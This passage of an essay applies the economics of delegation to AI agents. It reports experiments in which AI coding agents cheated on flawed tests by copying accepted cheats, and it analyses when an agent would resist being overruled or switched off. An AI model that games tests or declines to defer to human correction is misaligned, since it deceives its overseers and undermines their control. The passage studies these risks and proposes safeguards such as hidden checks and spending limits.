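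The habit of cheating didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat get accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a wrong test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower.

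The multitask model explains only part of this. An employee neglects unmeasured work because the measured work earns a bonus, but these agents earned nothing when the system accepted their code. Vaid suggests that they took acceptance as permission, and that they also found a method that worked in the record. A note that the test was wrong cut copying from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1, which fits the first explanation, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. Much as Baker advises, a shop should be careful about announcing a target it knows to be flawed, and should accept work only after checks that the agent can't see.

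### Does autonomy come first where checking is cheap?

Because flawed measures are so risky, organizations will probably give AI agents autonomy first where people can easily check the results. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. More computing keeps reducing the cost of automation, but human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. They use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify, and sort work into four zones.

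| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. This fits the prediction that people delegate work they can check, but it is weak evidence because developers can also train AI more easily on tasks that a computer can score. AI may have spread in programming because it was good at programming, whether or not anyone checked the code.

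Catalini and colleagues don't expect the cost of checking to keep AI agents out of the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose an agent does a job that earns the shop $50, but has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that causes $2,000 of damage. The shop bears $200 of that damage and its customers bear the rest. A reliable check costs $60. The shop makes $40 on average without the check and loses $10 with it, so it lets the agent work unchecked, although the expected damage of $100 is twice what the job earns. The prediction may therefore be right about where autonomy comes first, but people may still delegate work they can't check.

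Checking might also become more expensive. People learn to judge work partly by doing the simpler parts of it, and Catalini and colleagues worry that automating those parts will leave fewer experts to check the rest. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting with it. This suggests those occupations have fewer beginners, but it will take years to find out whether they will also have fewer experts.

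### Work that experts can barely judge

Work with no answer key is a harder test of AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree about which proposal in these pairs is better 77 percent of the time.

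The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Fable 5 agreed 69 percent of the time on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

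A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. Still, the results suggest that hard-to-measure work would be slow to move to AI because people can't easily check it and AI isn't yet very good at it. Hong (2026) found something similar for work closer to an office job in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where six models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

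### Better measures, AI reviewers and trust

Measurement can improve, and the refund example shows how much that could be worth. If the shop could measure time well spent on faults, it could pay $20 an hour for refunds and $40 for faults, and the assistant would do two hours of refunds and six of faults. After subtracting the cost of his extra effort, the gain is $80 a day, which is the most the shop should pay for a reliable measure. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that where work is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, the cost of verification should become less of an obstacle as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to turn more of the world into data. But that would make more work automatable as well as checkable, so the gap between what can be automated and what can be checked won't necessarily close.

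*TASTE* used discussion and careful selection to turn a very noisy judgment into a usable test, but only by leaving out pairs where researchers were unsure or the scores were close. A model trained on the remaining pairs might judge the easy cases well but be no better on the ones that researchers argue about.

AI can do some of the checking too. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews, so that its approval gives false confidence. Vaid's reviewer is a partial counterexample, because it ran on the same model as the agents that cheated and still caught nearly every cheat. But anyone who reads code can recognize a program that simply returns the answer a test expects. There is no equally clear sign of a poor research proposal, and the *TASTE* results suggest that current models would be unreliable at reviewing proposals.

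The other objection is that firms already delegate a great deal of work that they can't measure. They hire research directors, editors and lawyers, and mostly pay them salaries. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom, who assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and that a subordinate on a fixed wage is willing to divide that work between tasks however the principal asks. But the principal shouldn't add a strong reward for the part she can measure.

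A shop can do something similar with an AI agent by giving it instructions without numerical targets. But it can't remove the targets the developer used in training, and if those rewarded the appearance of good work, the agent may keep producing work that only looks good. The shop then has to decide whether it trusts the agent to look into the kettles when nobody is counting. A manager usually comes to trust an employee by working with him for years, and the employee knows he could lose his job if he lets her down.

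## Can authority be lent and taken back?

The employee has to trust the manager too. If the manager lets him choose the shop's new products, she can still cancel his choice the next day, and no court would stop her. Baker, Gibbons and Kevin Murphy started from this fact in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They wrote that decision rights inside a firm are "loaned, not owned", so delegation is a promise not to overrule the employee. This promise is a kind of relational contract, an informal understanding that both sides keep only because they value the continuing relationship.

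### A promise not to interfere

Suppose the assistant proposes one new product line a year. Four out of five earn the shop $2,750 each, and the fifth, the kind he most enjoys working on, loses $3,000. If the manager accepts everything, she gains an average of $1,600 a year. If she refuses the bad lines, he loses interest and finds a product only every other year, so she gains an average of $1,100. Accepting everything is therefore worth $500 a year more to her than refusing the bad lines.

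When a bad line comes up, she can save $3,000 by refusing it, but the assistant will never believe her promise again. Write *D* for what she saves by overruling him today, *V* for the yearly value of the arrangement and *r* for the interest rate. Losing *V* every year from next year on costs her *V*/*r* in today's money, so she keeps the promise as long as

*D* ≤ *V*/*r*.

Here that means 3,000 ≤ 500/*r*, which holds at interest rates up to about 17 percent. A manager who expects to leave next year, or whose shop may close, cares less about the future and will break the promise sooner.

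If the manager limits first orders so that a bad line can lose only $2,000, the arrangement is worth $700 a year and she can keep her word at interest rates up to 35 percent. A spending limit therefore both protects her from the assistant's mistakes and makes her promise to him more believable.

### Why a better-informed boss may delegate less

If the manager couldn't tell the good lines from the bad ones, she would never be tempted to refuse a proposal, because each would be worth $1,600 to her on average and refusing would earn her nothing. With a free tool that identifies the bad lines, she would refuse the next bad one if her interest rate were 20 percent. The assistant would know this and search less, so her average gain would fall from $1,600 to $1,100. At an interest rate of 10 percent, she would keep her promise and the tool would do no harm.

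In Aghion and Tirole's model, the assistant searches less because his manager is likely to find her own answer, whereas here he searches less because he stops believing that she will accept his.

She could make the delegation binding by selling him the product business. As its owner, he could stock what he liked, and all she could do is charge him a good price at the start. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy treated selling a unit as the way to delegate formally. But after the sale, she would also be unable to block proposals much worse than any he has made so far.

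### How much a promise can cover

Alonso and Matouschek apply the same test to a subordinate who is well informed but biased. In their model, the manager deals each time with a new assistant who knows how she treated the earlier ones. If she breaks her word once, all later assistants expect her to use their advice against them, so she learns only what a biased adviser can credibly report.

At the refund desk, with a $10 bias, her average loss was 0.0087 under the best cap and 0.031 when she only asked for advice, so keeping her promise saves her about 0.022 per refund. Breaking it lets her trim $10 from one refund, which gains her 0.010. She would therefore keep the promise even if the interest rate between one refund and the next were 220 percent. With a $30 bias, breaking it gains her 0.090, and she would keep it only if the interest rate were no higher than about 33 percent.

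The shop handles 1,000 refunds a month, so either promise is safe. But if the $30 figures applied to a decision that came up only every five years, the promise would fail at any annual interest rate above about 6 percent. Authority over rare decisions is therefore harder to lend than authority over frequent ones, even when the subordinate's bias is the same.

Alonso and Matouschek show that a manager whose promises aren't credible enough to sustain a cap should offer a short menu of options instead. Their example is a dean who lets a department make two junior job offers or one senior offer, but not three junior ones. Outsourcing the decision, which leaves the other party free to choose anything, can be best only for a manager whose promises have very little credibility. A manager who could credibly promise complete freedom could also credibly promise freedom up to a cap, which is better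 for her.

### Paying people with power

A firm that can't pay an employee for good decisions can instead promise him more authority later. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies how such promises affect a firm over time. An earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), sets out the model. Each year the owner can choose a safe project herself or let the employee choose. His preferred project is always available, but hers is available only some of the time, and she can't see when. If he picks his own, she can't tell whether he passed over hers or it was unavailable.

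Suppose each person's favorite project is worth 10 to that person and 2 to the other, and the safe project is worth 6 to both. If the owner's favorite is available 60 percent of the time, and the employee picks it whenever he can and his own favorite otherwise, she averages 6.8, compared with 6 from the safe project. To encourage him to do this, she keeps track of his choices. If he picks her favorite often enough, she eventually lets him decide permanently. If he doesn't, she takes the decision back for good or ends the relationship.

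Once he has permanent control, he always picks his own favorite and she gets 2 a year, less than if she had never delegated. She puts up with it because he would leave if she broke her promise, and then she would get nothing. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) uses this to explain why Sears kept its mail-order catalog for years after analysts had advised closing it. The catalog had once brought in much of the company's revenue, and its managers had gained power year after year as a reward. A division that large could also have defended itself in other ways, so the Sears case illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

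Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated delegation*, reach nearly the opposite result. Their subordinate wants to fund every project, and the principal rewards him for restraint now by allowing some bad projects later. But she can always freeze spending, so she can't credibly promise to fund bad projects forever, and he loses autonomy over time. The subordinate's final position depends on what the principal gets if she breaks her promise. In the model by Li and colleagues, the owner would get nothing, which is worse than keeping the promise.

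Subordinates can also gain power by waiting. In Wenhao Li's *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (2023), the principal sets new limits each period and can't commit to future ones, and the subordinate can wait instead of choosing. If he is patient enough, she ends up giving him full discretion. A manager who raises an AI agent's spending limit whenever it reports that it found nothing suitable could also end up giving it full discretion, but only if the agent had some reason to hold out.

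Li and colleagues also show that this drift doesn't happen if the owner can see which projects were available, because she then knows at once whether the employee let her down and doesn't have to judge him by a running count. Seeing the available options could also help with AI agents, whose logs can show which suppliers they looked at, as long as the logs are complete.

### Oticon takes authority back

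*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) reconstructs how the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon delegated a great deal of authority in 1991 and withdrew much of it five years later. Oticon's market share had fallen from 15 percent in 1979 to 7 percent in 1987. A new chief executive, Lars Kolind, replaced the departments at headquarters with what he called the spaghetti organization. Any employee could propose a project, people chose which projects to join, and project leaders negotiated their staff's pay. Kolind and three other managers sat on a committee that approved projects and reviewed them every three months.

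Oticon soon halved the time it took to develop a product, and its profit margin rose from 1.8 percent in 1991 to 17.9 percent in 1994. But the committee very often stepped into projects it had already approved, stopping some and moving people off others. Foss argues that this badly hurt motivation, because employees learned that the authority they had been using wasn't theirs.

From 1996 Oticon added a layer of managers, who appointed the project leaders and limited the leaders' say over pay. The new managers started most projects, but they took great care not to interfere once a project was approved. Under the earlier condition, Oticon's promise was now easier to keep because it covered less.

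The evidence that interference did the damage is weaker than the story suggests. Foss relied mainly on other people's accounts, written during the 1990s, and on interviews with Kolind and a personnel manager. The free market in projects had other problems too. Nobody tracked how much time people spent on each project, and project leaders poached one another's staff. The company's financial results don't show much harm either. Sales more than doubled between 1991 and 1996 and rose another 73 percent by 1999, when the margin was back at 17.9 percent. Some of that later growth probably came from products developed in the spaghetti years, such as the first fully digital hearing aid, so it doesn't show that taking authority back was good for the company.

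### Overruling an AI agent

Now let an AI agent propose the product lines, and assume it searches just as hard after a refusal. If the manager accepts everything, she gains $1,600 a year as before. If she refuses the bad lines, she gains $2,200, because the agent still finds a product every year. A promise not to interfere was worth $500 a year with the human assistant. With the AI agent it would cost her $600 a year, so she shouldn't make one. (This assumes that the agent doesn't learn from her refusals to make bad lines look good.)

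Authority is safer to lend when it costs little to take back. Suppose the shop is considering letting an AI agent handle its purchasing. The change is equally likely to gain $1,000 a month or lose $1,500 a month, and the manager will know which after one month. She would expect to lose $3,000 if she had to commit for a year, but to gain $5,250 over the year if she could stop after a month at no cost. She should try it as long as stopping would cost less than $10,500. A company might therefore give an AI agent more authority than it would give a new employee with the same expected performance, to find out how well the agent does.

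### When the right to revoke is empty

Stopping the agent may become harder over time. After it has handled refunds for three years, the assistant who used to do them may have left. The shop may have promised customers an answer within a minute, which no person could give. The agent's instructions, records and connections to other software may work only with one supplier's system. The manager can still switch the agent off, but she would then have nobody to process 1,000 refunds a month.

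If going back to human staff would cost *K*, and leaving the agent in charge loses the shop *L* a year compared with good human staff, she gains from taking the decision back only when

*L* > *rK*.

With a *K* of $40,000 and an interest rate of 10 percent, she should put up with losses of up to $4,000 a year. Her formal authority is the same as on the first day, but she has much less reason to use it. The supplier can exploit this: if the agent is as good as human staff, the supplier can charge almost $4,000 a year more than the staff would cost, and she still wouldn't gain by going back.

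Being able to switch to another supplier's agent would limit the price increase, but it wouldn't restore the shop's ability to do the work itself or help much if the agents shared a fault. Lost skill can also make the agent's mistakes harder to notice, which *K* leaves out. Someone who hasn't decided a refund in three years may not notice that the agent is getting refunds wrong, so the manager may not know *L* either.

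She can pay to keep the option open. Having a person handle 5 percent of refunds, at six minutes each and $30 an hour, costs $1,800 a year. If this lowers *K* from $40,000 to $10,000, the largest loss the shop would have to accept falls from $4,000 a year to $1,000. Whether that is worth $1,800 depends on how likely the agent is to get worse or the supplier to raise its price. The models of delegation don't help much here, because in them the boss loses only goodwill by taking a decision back.

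### Does a track record survive an update?

An employee who did well last year is the same person this year, but an AI agent can keep its name and permissions while a different model makes the decisions. The agent's old record is then weaker evidence, though it still counts because developers usually build a new version to behave like the old one or better.

Suppose the old model got one refund in 200 wrong. The manager thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the new one is just as good and a 10 percent chance that a flaw makes it get one in 20 wrong. The error rate she expects nearly doubles, to about one in 105. If she then checks 100 refunds and finds no mistakes, the chance of the flaw falls to about 0.1 percent. So for common mistakes, the agent can earn its reputation back in a day or two.

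But 100 checks would reveal almost nothing about rare mistakes. After an update, an agent should therefore lose little of its authority over small, frequent decisions and more over large, unusual ones.

The shop can also test a new model on all 12,000 of last year's refunds before letting it decide new ones, which it can't do with a new employee. That would catch many flaws, but not those that appear only with new products or when the agent can tell that the cases are old.

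Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes to adjust an AI's authority continuously as evidence comes in. The organization keeps a separate, validated way of reaching a recommendation and acts on a mixture of the two:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

At α = 0 the AI has no influence, and at α = 1 it decides alone. Bayesian learning, which revises probabilities as new evidence arrives, estimates how far the organization can rely on the AI. The policy then sets α, taking later decisions into account. The AI's stated confidence is only one input to the policy, because an AI can be confident and wrong.

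A much simpler rule illustrates the idea. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's estimate is the manager's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the AI's typical error is $14 and the manager's is $17, the AI gets a weight of 0.6, and the combined estimate has a typical error of only $11. If the AI recommends a refund of $80 and the manager would pay $50, the shop pays $68. After an update to the AI, she might assume its typical error is $24 until she has checked some refunds. The AI's weight then falls to one third, and the shop pays $60.

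Dixon tested the full policy in simulations against five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The full policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight toward the reference recommendation did better. The full policy had an advantage because the scores measured the same governance objective it was built to maximize. In a replay of historical markets, its investment performance was only competitive.

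Mixing works for amounts of money, but a shop can't sign 60 percent of a contract with one supplier. The proposal also needs someone to keep a reference recommendation up to date, and a company that has run with α near 1 for years may see little point in paying for that. It would also suit few human subordinates, because an assistant whose authority changed every week with his latest results would be in the same position as Oticon's project teams.

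### A subordinate that accepts being overruled

So far the AI agent has accepted a refusal because the software gives it no choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine that could disable its off switch would choose not to. Their machine is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch the machine off.

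An agent might think a supplier contract has an 80 percent chance of gaining its manager $1,000 and a 20 percent chance of losing her $2,000. Signing at once is worth $400 on average. If the manager can tell whether the contract is good, asking her first is worth $800 on average, because she will stop a bad one. The agent has no reason to resist being overruled, since it can infer from a refusal that the contract was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

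But people make mistakes. If the manager gives the wrong answer with probability ε whether the contract is good or bad, asking her is worth 800 − 1,200ε, which beats signing at once only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the agent is 99 percent sure the contract is good, asking is better only if she is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. A machine that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first tells the machine what she wants. If she isn't fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

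The result also depends on the agent sharing the human's goals. If training had led the agent to value every signed contract at an extra $2,500, it would sign even the bad contract without asking. A biased agent may therefore need limits that it can't remove.

Even an unbiased agent may stop deferring as the manager gets out of practice. If her error rate rises from 1 percent to 5 percent because she now decides so few cases herself, an agent that is 99 percent sure it is right would estimate that it serves her better by not asking. That estimate could be wrong, so the shop shouldn't let the agent decide whether the off switch works.

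## Which firms give their managers more discretion?

According to the models so far, a boss should delegate more when she knows little herself, when her subordinate wants much the same things as she does, and when decisions can't wait. To test this on real firms, economists first have to measure discretion. Organization charts are the easiest source, but Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen's (2014) survey of this research, *Incomplete contracts and the internal organization of firms*, warns that a chart may not show who holds real power.

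Another measure of discretion is whether a firm has profit centers, units whose managers control some of their own budget and answer for the profit. This measure relies on a fact about the firm rather than someone's opinion, but it is crude because a firm can judge managers on profits they have little power to change.

Asking managers what they may do is better, though more expensive. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters. They also asked who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing. Interviewers scored these three answers from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the plant manager does). A manager who needed sign-off but had never been refused scored 4, and one who got it about 80 percent of the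 time scored 3. The scale therefore measures real authority, and an AI agent whose manager approved everything it proposed would score 4, even though it could do nothing without her approval.

In 2006, the team interviewed managers by telephone at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries. About 45 percent of the firms they approached took part. The managers didn't know that anyone was scoring them, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. At 72 firms, a different interviewer also called a second plant, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51. This suggests that about half of the variation in scores comes from interview error or from differences between plants of the same firm.

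Plant managers had the most discretion in countries such as Sweden, Britain and the United States, and the least in Greece and Asia. But country and industry did not explain about 81 percent of the variation. If AI follows the same pattern, two firms in the same country and industry may give their AI agents very different amounts of discretion.

### Learning from other firms

*Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2007) models a boss who relies on public information, mainly the experience of other firms. Her subordinate knows his own firm better but doesn't always act in her interest.

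Suppose the mail-order shop is adopting a new returns system, which it can set up in two ways. One way is right for 80 percent of shops, but nobody knows in advance which one. The assistant picks the right way for this shop 72 percent of the time. The manager can only choose whichever way has turned out to be right for more of the other shops so far. The table gives her chance of choosing correctly.

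| Lead of one way over the other | If it is right for 80% of shops | If it is right for 75% of shops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 shop | 68% | 63% |
| 2 shops | 76% | 70% |
| 3 shops | 79% | 73% |

The boss should leave the choice to the assistant until one way is ahead by two shops in the first case, or by three in the second. If the better way is right for only 70 percent of shops, other shops' experience can never make her as accurate as the assistant. So bosses should delegate more in industries where firms differ a lot, and in firms near the technological frontier, which have few others to copy. Young firms should also delegate more, because they have little experience of their own.

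Acemoglu and colleagues tested this on 3,570 French manufacturers from a 1997 survey, 30 percent of which had profit centers. Allowing for other differences between firms, those under five years old were 17 percentage points more likely to have profit centers than those aged 20 or more. A firm whose productivity was 10 percent closer to that of its industry's leaders was 1.7 points more likely to have them. They measured how much firms in an industry differ by the gap in annual productivity growth between fast-improving and slow-improving firms. Where that gap was 10 percentage points wider, firms were 3 points more likely to have profit centers. They found similar patterns in Britain, where they measured whether a workplace could recruit staff without consulting headquarters.

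These results are correlations, and some depend on how the frontier is measured. When the benchmark was the 90th percentile of productivity instead of the 99th, the estimates for the frontier and the variety of firms fell and were no longer statistically significant. The age result held in every version, ranging from 13 to 22 points. But a single survey can't separate a firm's age from the period when it was founded, and firms founded in the 1990s may have copied the management fashions of the time.

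Delegation might also cause the variety, since managers who are free to decide will make different choices. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used British figures for the same industries to predict the French ones. The estimated effect of variety became at least four times as large but much less certain. This method removes accidents and errors specific to the French data, but it doesn't help if some industries encourage both variety and delegation in every country.

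If the mechanism carried over, companies would give AI agents the most discretion in novel and fast-changing work, where the companies have the fewest examples to copy. But the assistant in this model is useful because he knows how his shop differs from others. An AI agent may be much better than he is at general problems and still not know that the shop's loading bay floods every spring. Without access to the shop's records, it has little more than public information, which the manager could get herself. So novelty is a reason to give an AI agent discretion only if the agent can also learn about the particular firm.

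### Trust

Bloom and colleagues built on Garicano's model, in which workers pass hard problems up to an expert. They added the possibility that a plant manager knows the right answer but does something else, such as buying an overpriced machine from a seller who bribed him. The boss therefore has to consider how likely the manager is to do the right thing.

For example, suppose each decision the assistant refers to the manager costs $6 of her time, and each bad decision costs the shop $100. If she believes he will act properly 97 percent of the time, she expects leaving a decision to him to cost $3 on average, so she should delegate. If she believes he will do so only 90 percent of the time, she expects it to cost $10 and should decide herself, even though his actual behavior could be the same in both cases.

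Bloom and colleagues measured trust by the share of people around a firm's headquarters who agreed in another survey that "most people can be trusted". It ranged from 13 percent in Assam in India to 76 percent in Norrland in Sweden. Firms in high-trust regions gave their plant managers more discretion, even compared with similar firms in the same country. But the effect is modest, since moving from Assam to Norrland would raise a firm's discretion score by only 0.37 of a standard deviation.

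Regions differ in many ways besides trust, so the study's best evidence comes from multinationals. Bloom and colleagues had data on 422 foreign-owned plants, including how much people in the owner's country trusted people in the plant's country. A French company, for instance, typically gave more discretion to a plant in Belgium than to one in Britain, because the French trust Belgians more. This comparison controls for whatever is generally true of French companies or of plants in Britain.

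Delegation might still create trust, or something else about a pair of countries might produce both. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the similarity of the two countries' religions to predict how much their people trust each other. Religious similarity is much older than the firms, so the firms' delegation can't have caused it. With this method, the estimated effect of trust nearly doubled, though with a wide margin of error. The method is credible as long as religious similarity affects delegation only through trust, which is debatable because people with similar religions may also want similar things or understand each other more easily. The result held after controlling for distance, language, colonial ties and legal origin.

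The estimated effect of trust was also about three times as large when the chief executive and the plant manager worked at different sites as when they shared one. This makes sense if a boss who can watch her subordinate has less need to trust him. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

In India, distrust seems to have kept firms small. Aghion and colleagues describe field experiments in which a firm's size depended mainly on the number of adult men in the owner's family. Owners left major decisions only to relatives because they feared outsiders would steal.

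Low trust could limit the discretion of AI agents in the same way, however competent they are. With the figures above, a manager who believes an agent acts properly 90 percent of the time will keep making the decisions herself, even if the true figure is 99 percent. She will also see less of the agent's work, which makes it harder to discover her mistake.

But low trust in people could equally push firms toward AI. An owner who fears that an outside manager will steal may prefer software, which can't keep the money for itself. The results for multinationals suggest that trust in the particular party matters more than trust in general, and for an AI agent that party may be the company that developed it. Trust might also matter less if the agent records everything it does and somebody reads the records, since the agent would then be a bit like a plant manager who works at the same site as the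 chief executive.

### Competition and recessions

Competition could increase or reduce delegation. A firm with many rivals may need faster decisions, which favors letting local managers decide, but it also has more firms to learn from, which weakens the case for relying on those managers. In practice, firms that face more competition delegate more. In the French data, a firm with a profit margin 10 percentage points higher, which usually means weaker competition, was 6.6 percentage points less likely to have profit centers. Bloom and colleagues also found more discretion at plants with more competitors, but the estimate fell by more than half once they controlled for management quality, bonuses, family ownership and religion.

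These are correlations too. A 1989 trade agreement between Canada and the United States offers better evidence, because it exposed American firms in some industries to new competition by removing tariffs. According to Aghion and colleagues, Guadalupe and Wulf found that firms facing this competition became more decentralized. Their data came from organization charts, so it is less clear that real authority also moved down the hierarchy.

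Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, took the 2006 interviews from ten rich countries and followed the firms through the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009. In the sectors that the crisis hit hardest, decentralized firms did better than centralized ones. The opposite was also plausible, since headquarters may have to force through cuts that plant managers would resist. The worst-hit industries also had the largest increase in products added and dropped, which suggests that local managers helped by adapting quickly. Managers' fear of bankruptcy and changes in the cost of coordination did not explain the result.

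The recession is a credible outside shock, because the interviews took place before it and no plant manager caused it. But it didn't determine which firms were already decentralized, and those firms may have coped better for other reasons, such as having more skilled staff. The finding also concerns whether discretion helped firms, and firms don't necessarily grant discretion whenever it would help them.

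A 2017 draft of the same study by Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in decentralization explained about 15 percent of the differences in economic growth between countries after the crisis. That is a lot to infer from medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries, and the abstract of the published version omits the figure. The abstract does say that decentralization will be the wrong choice in many environments.

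Applied to AI, the result suggests that agents should get more discretion when conditions change quickly. If a supplier goes bankrupt overnight, an AI agent allowed to place orders can find a replacement before the manager wakes up. But she will have judged the agent on its record in normal times, which is little evidence of how it behaves when suppliers are failing. She might give it this discretion anyway if rival shops' agents would otherwise buy up the remaining stock.

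### Why a plant manager is an imperfect guide

A plant manager makes a few large decisions, while an AI agent may make thousands of small ones a day. Suppose a plant manager may spend up to $50,000 on a machine without asking and buys two machines a year. Suppose also that a large retailer's AI agent may refund up to $90 without asking and handles 2,000 refunds a day. The 2006 interviews measured discretion over investment by the largest sum a manager could spend without approval. By that measure, the plant manager has more than 500 times as much discretion as the agent. Yet the agent could pay out $180,000 in a day, which is more than the $100,000 the manager can spend on machines in a year.

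Scores based on sign-off are just as hard to carry over, because nobody can read 2,000 requests a day with much care.

Speed also increases the damage a mistake can do before anyone notices it. If headquarters reviews results once a month, a plant manager with a bad idea about hiring may take on two or three unsuitable people before the review. An AI agent that misreads the refund policy may apply its mistake to 60,000 customers in the same time.

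A company with 50 plants also has 50 managers, who make different mistakes and can learn from one another. If it put the same AI model in charge of all 50 plants, one flaw could affect every plant at once. If its competitors also used that model, the firms would tend to make the same choices and have less to learn from one another. In the economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a boss takes decisions back once she has seen enough other firms find out what works, which could take a long time if they all make the same choices.

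For an AI agent, a more useful measure of discretion would be the total it can spend, or the number of customers it can affect, before a person reviews its work. The retailer could keep the $90 limit and also stop the agent after, say, $20,000 of refunds in a day until somebody has checked a sample. Few plant managers would need a daily limit like that, because they don't make enough decisions in a day to reach it.

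## What happened when firms got new ways to watch or replace judgment?

Most of the surveys of plant managers compare firms at one moment, so they can't show what a firm does when checking gets easier. A better way to find out is to follow an industry as it adopts a new device. American trucking is a good case because two devices came into use in the late 1980s, one that let firms check on drivers and one that also let firms direct them.

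### Two computers for the same truck

Trucking companies used to know little about what a driver did during a trip. He could speed, which wears out the truck, then take a long break and still arrive on time. A trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, logged the truck's speed, sudden braking, idling and the length of each stop. The driver handed over the data, often on a floppy disk, when he got back.

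The other device, an electronic vehicle management system, cost $3,000 to $4,000. It recorded the same things and also showed the dispatcher where the truck was and let her send the driver messages. Without one, a driver on a long trip had to stop every three or four hours and find a phone, often with nothing to report.

Hubbard (2000), in *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies*, studied which companies bought trip recorders and tracking systems for their trucks, and why. In 1992, manufacturers and retailers with their own fleets had trip recorders on 8.8 percent of their trucks and tracking systems on 5.8 percent. Companies that haul other people's goods had trip recorders on 6.5 percent and tracking systems on 15.4 percent. These companies constantly need to find the next load, so they gain more from knowing where a truck is.

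Hubbard concluded that this kind of monitoring makes delegation more attractive when decisions about where to send trucks are routine, and less attractive when they aren't. A dispatcher who can see a truck has no reason to redirect it if it runs the same route every day, but she will want to choose where it goes if she could send it to any of ten customers.

### Why fewer drivers owned their trucks

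A driver who owns his truck has a good reason to look after it. But by industry convention, an owner can refuse any load, so a dispatcher who finds a profitable one for his return trip has to bargain with him, perhaps when she has no other driver within 300 miles. Baker and Hubbard (2004) argued in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* that on-board computers removed the main reason for drivers to own their trucks despite this problem, because a company that can see how its employees drive doesn't need ownership to make them take care of the trucks.

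Their data came from US census surveys of about 19,000 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had a computer, and 35,000 in 1992. Over those five years, the share of trucks owned by their drivers fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as California trucks that carried food long distances in refrigerated trailers. Driver ownership fell most in the groups where computers spread most. Baker and Hubbard estimated that the computers explained a quarter to a half of the overall fall.

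The effect was clearest on long trips, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and then rest. It was also larger for trailers that usually carry a load in both directions, where bargaining over the return trip is a problem. Both patterns fit the explanation. But only 426 of the 3,676 groups contained both kinds of driver in both years, and a simpler calculation that used all the groups found an effect close to zero. Baker and Hubbard reply that nearly half the groups had no driver-owners in either year, so computers couldn't have reduced ownership there.

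Among long-distance trucks with employed drivers, those with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further on a gallon than those without. Among driver-owned trucks, the difference was only 0.13 miles, and this estimate was imprecise. Recorders also help mechanics, but that should benefit both kinds of truck equally, so the extra 0.16 miles among employed drivers probably came from better driving. For a truck that covered 100,000 miles a year, this saved about $620 at the fuel prices of the time, more than the recorder cost.

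Better checking therefore reduced these drivers' authority, although checking afterwards is supposed to make delegation safer. This happened because the recorder showed how they drove, and a company that can check this has less need to motivate drivers with ownership and the freedom that comes with it. A device that measured only the profit from each truck might have had the opposite effect, as in Prendergast's argument about managers in distant countries.

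### Why some companies did more of their own hauling

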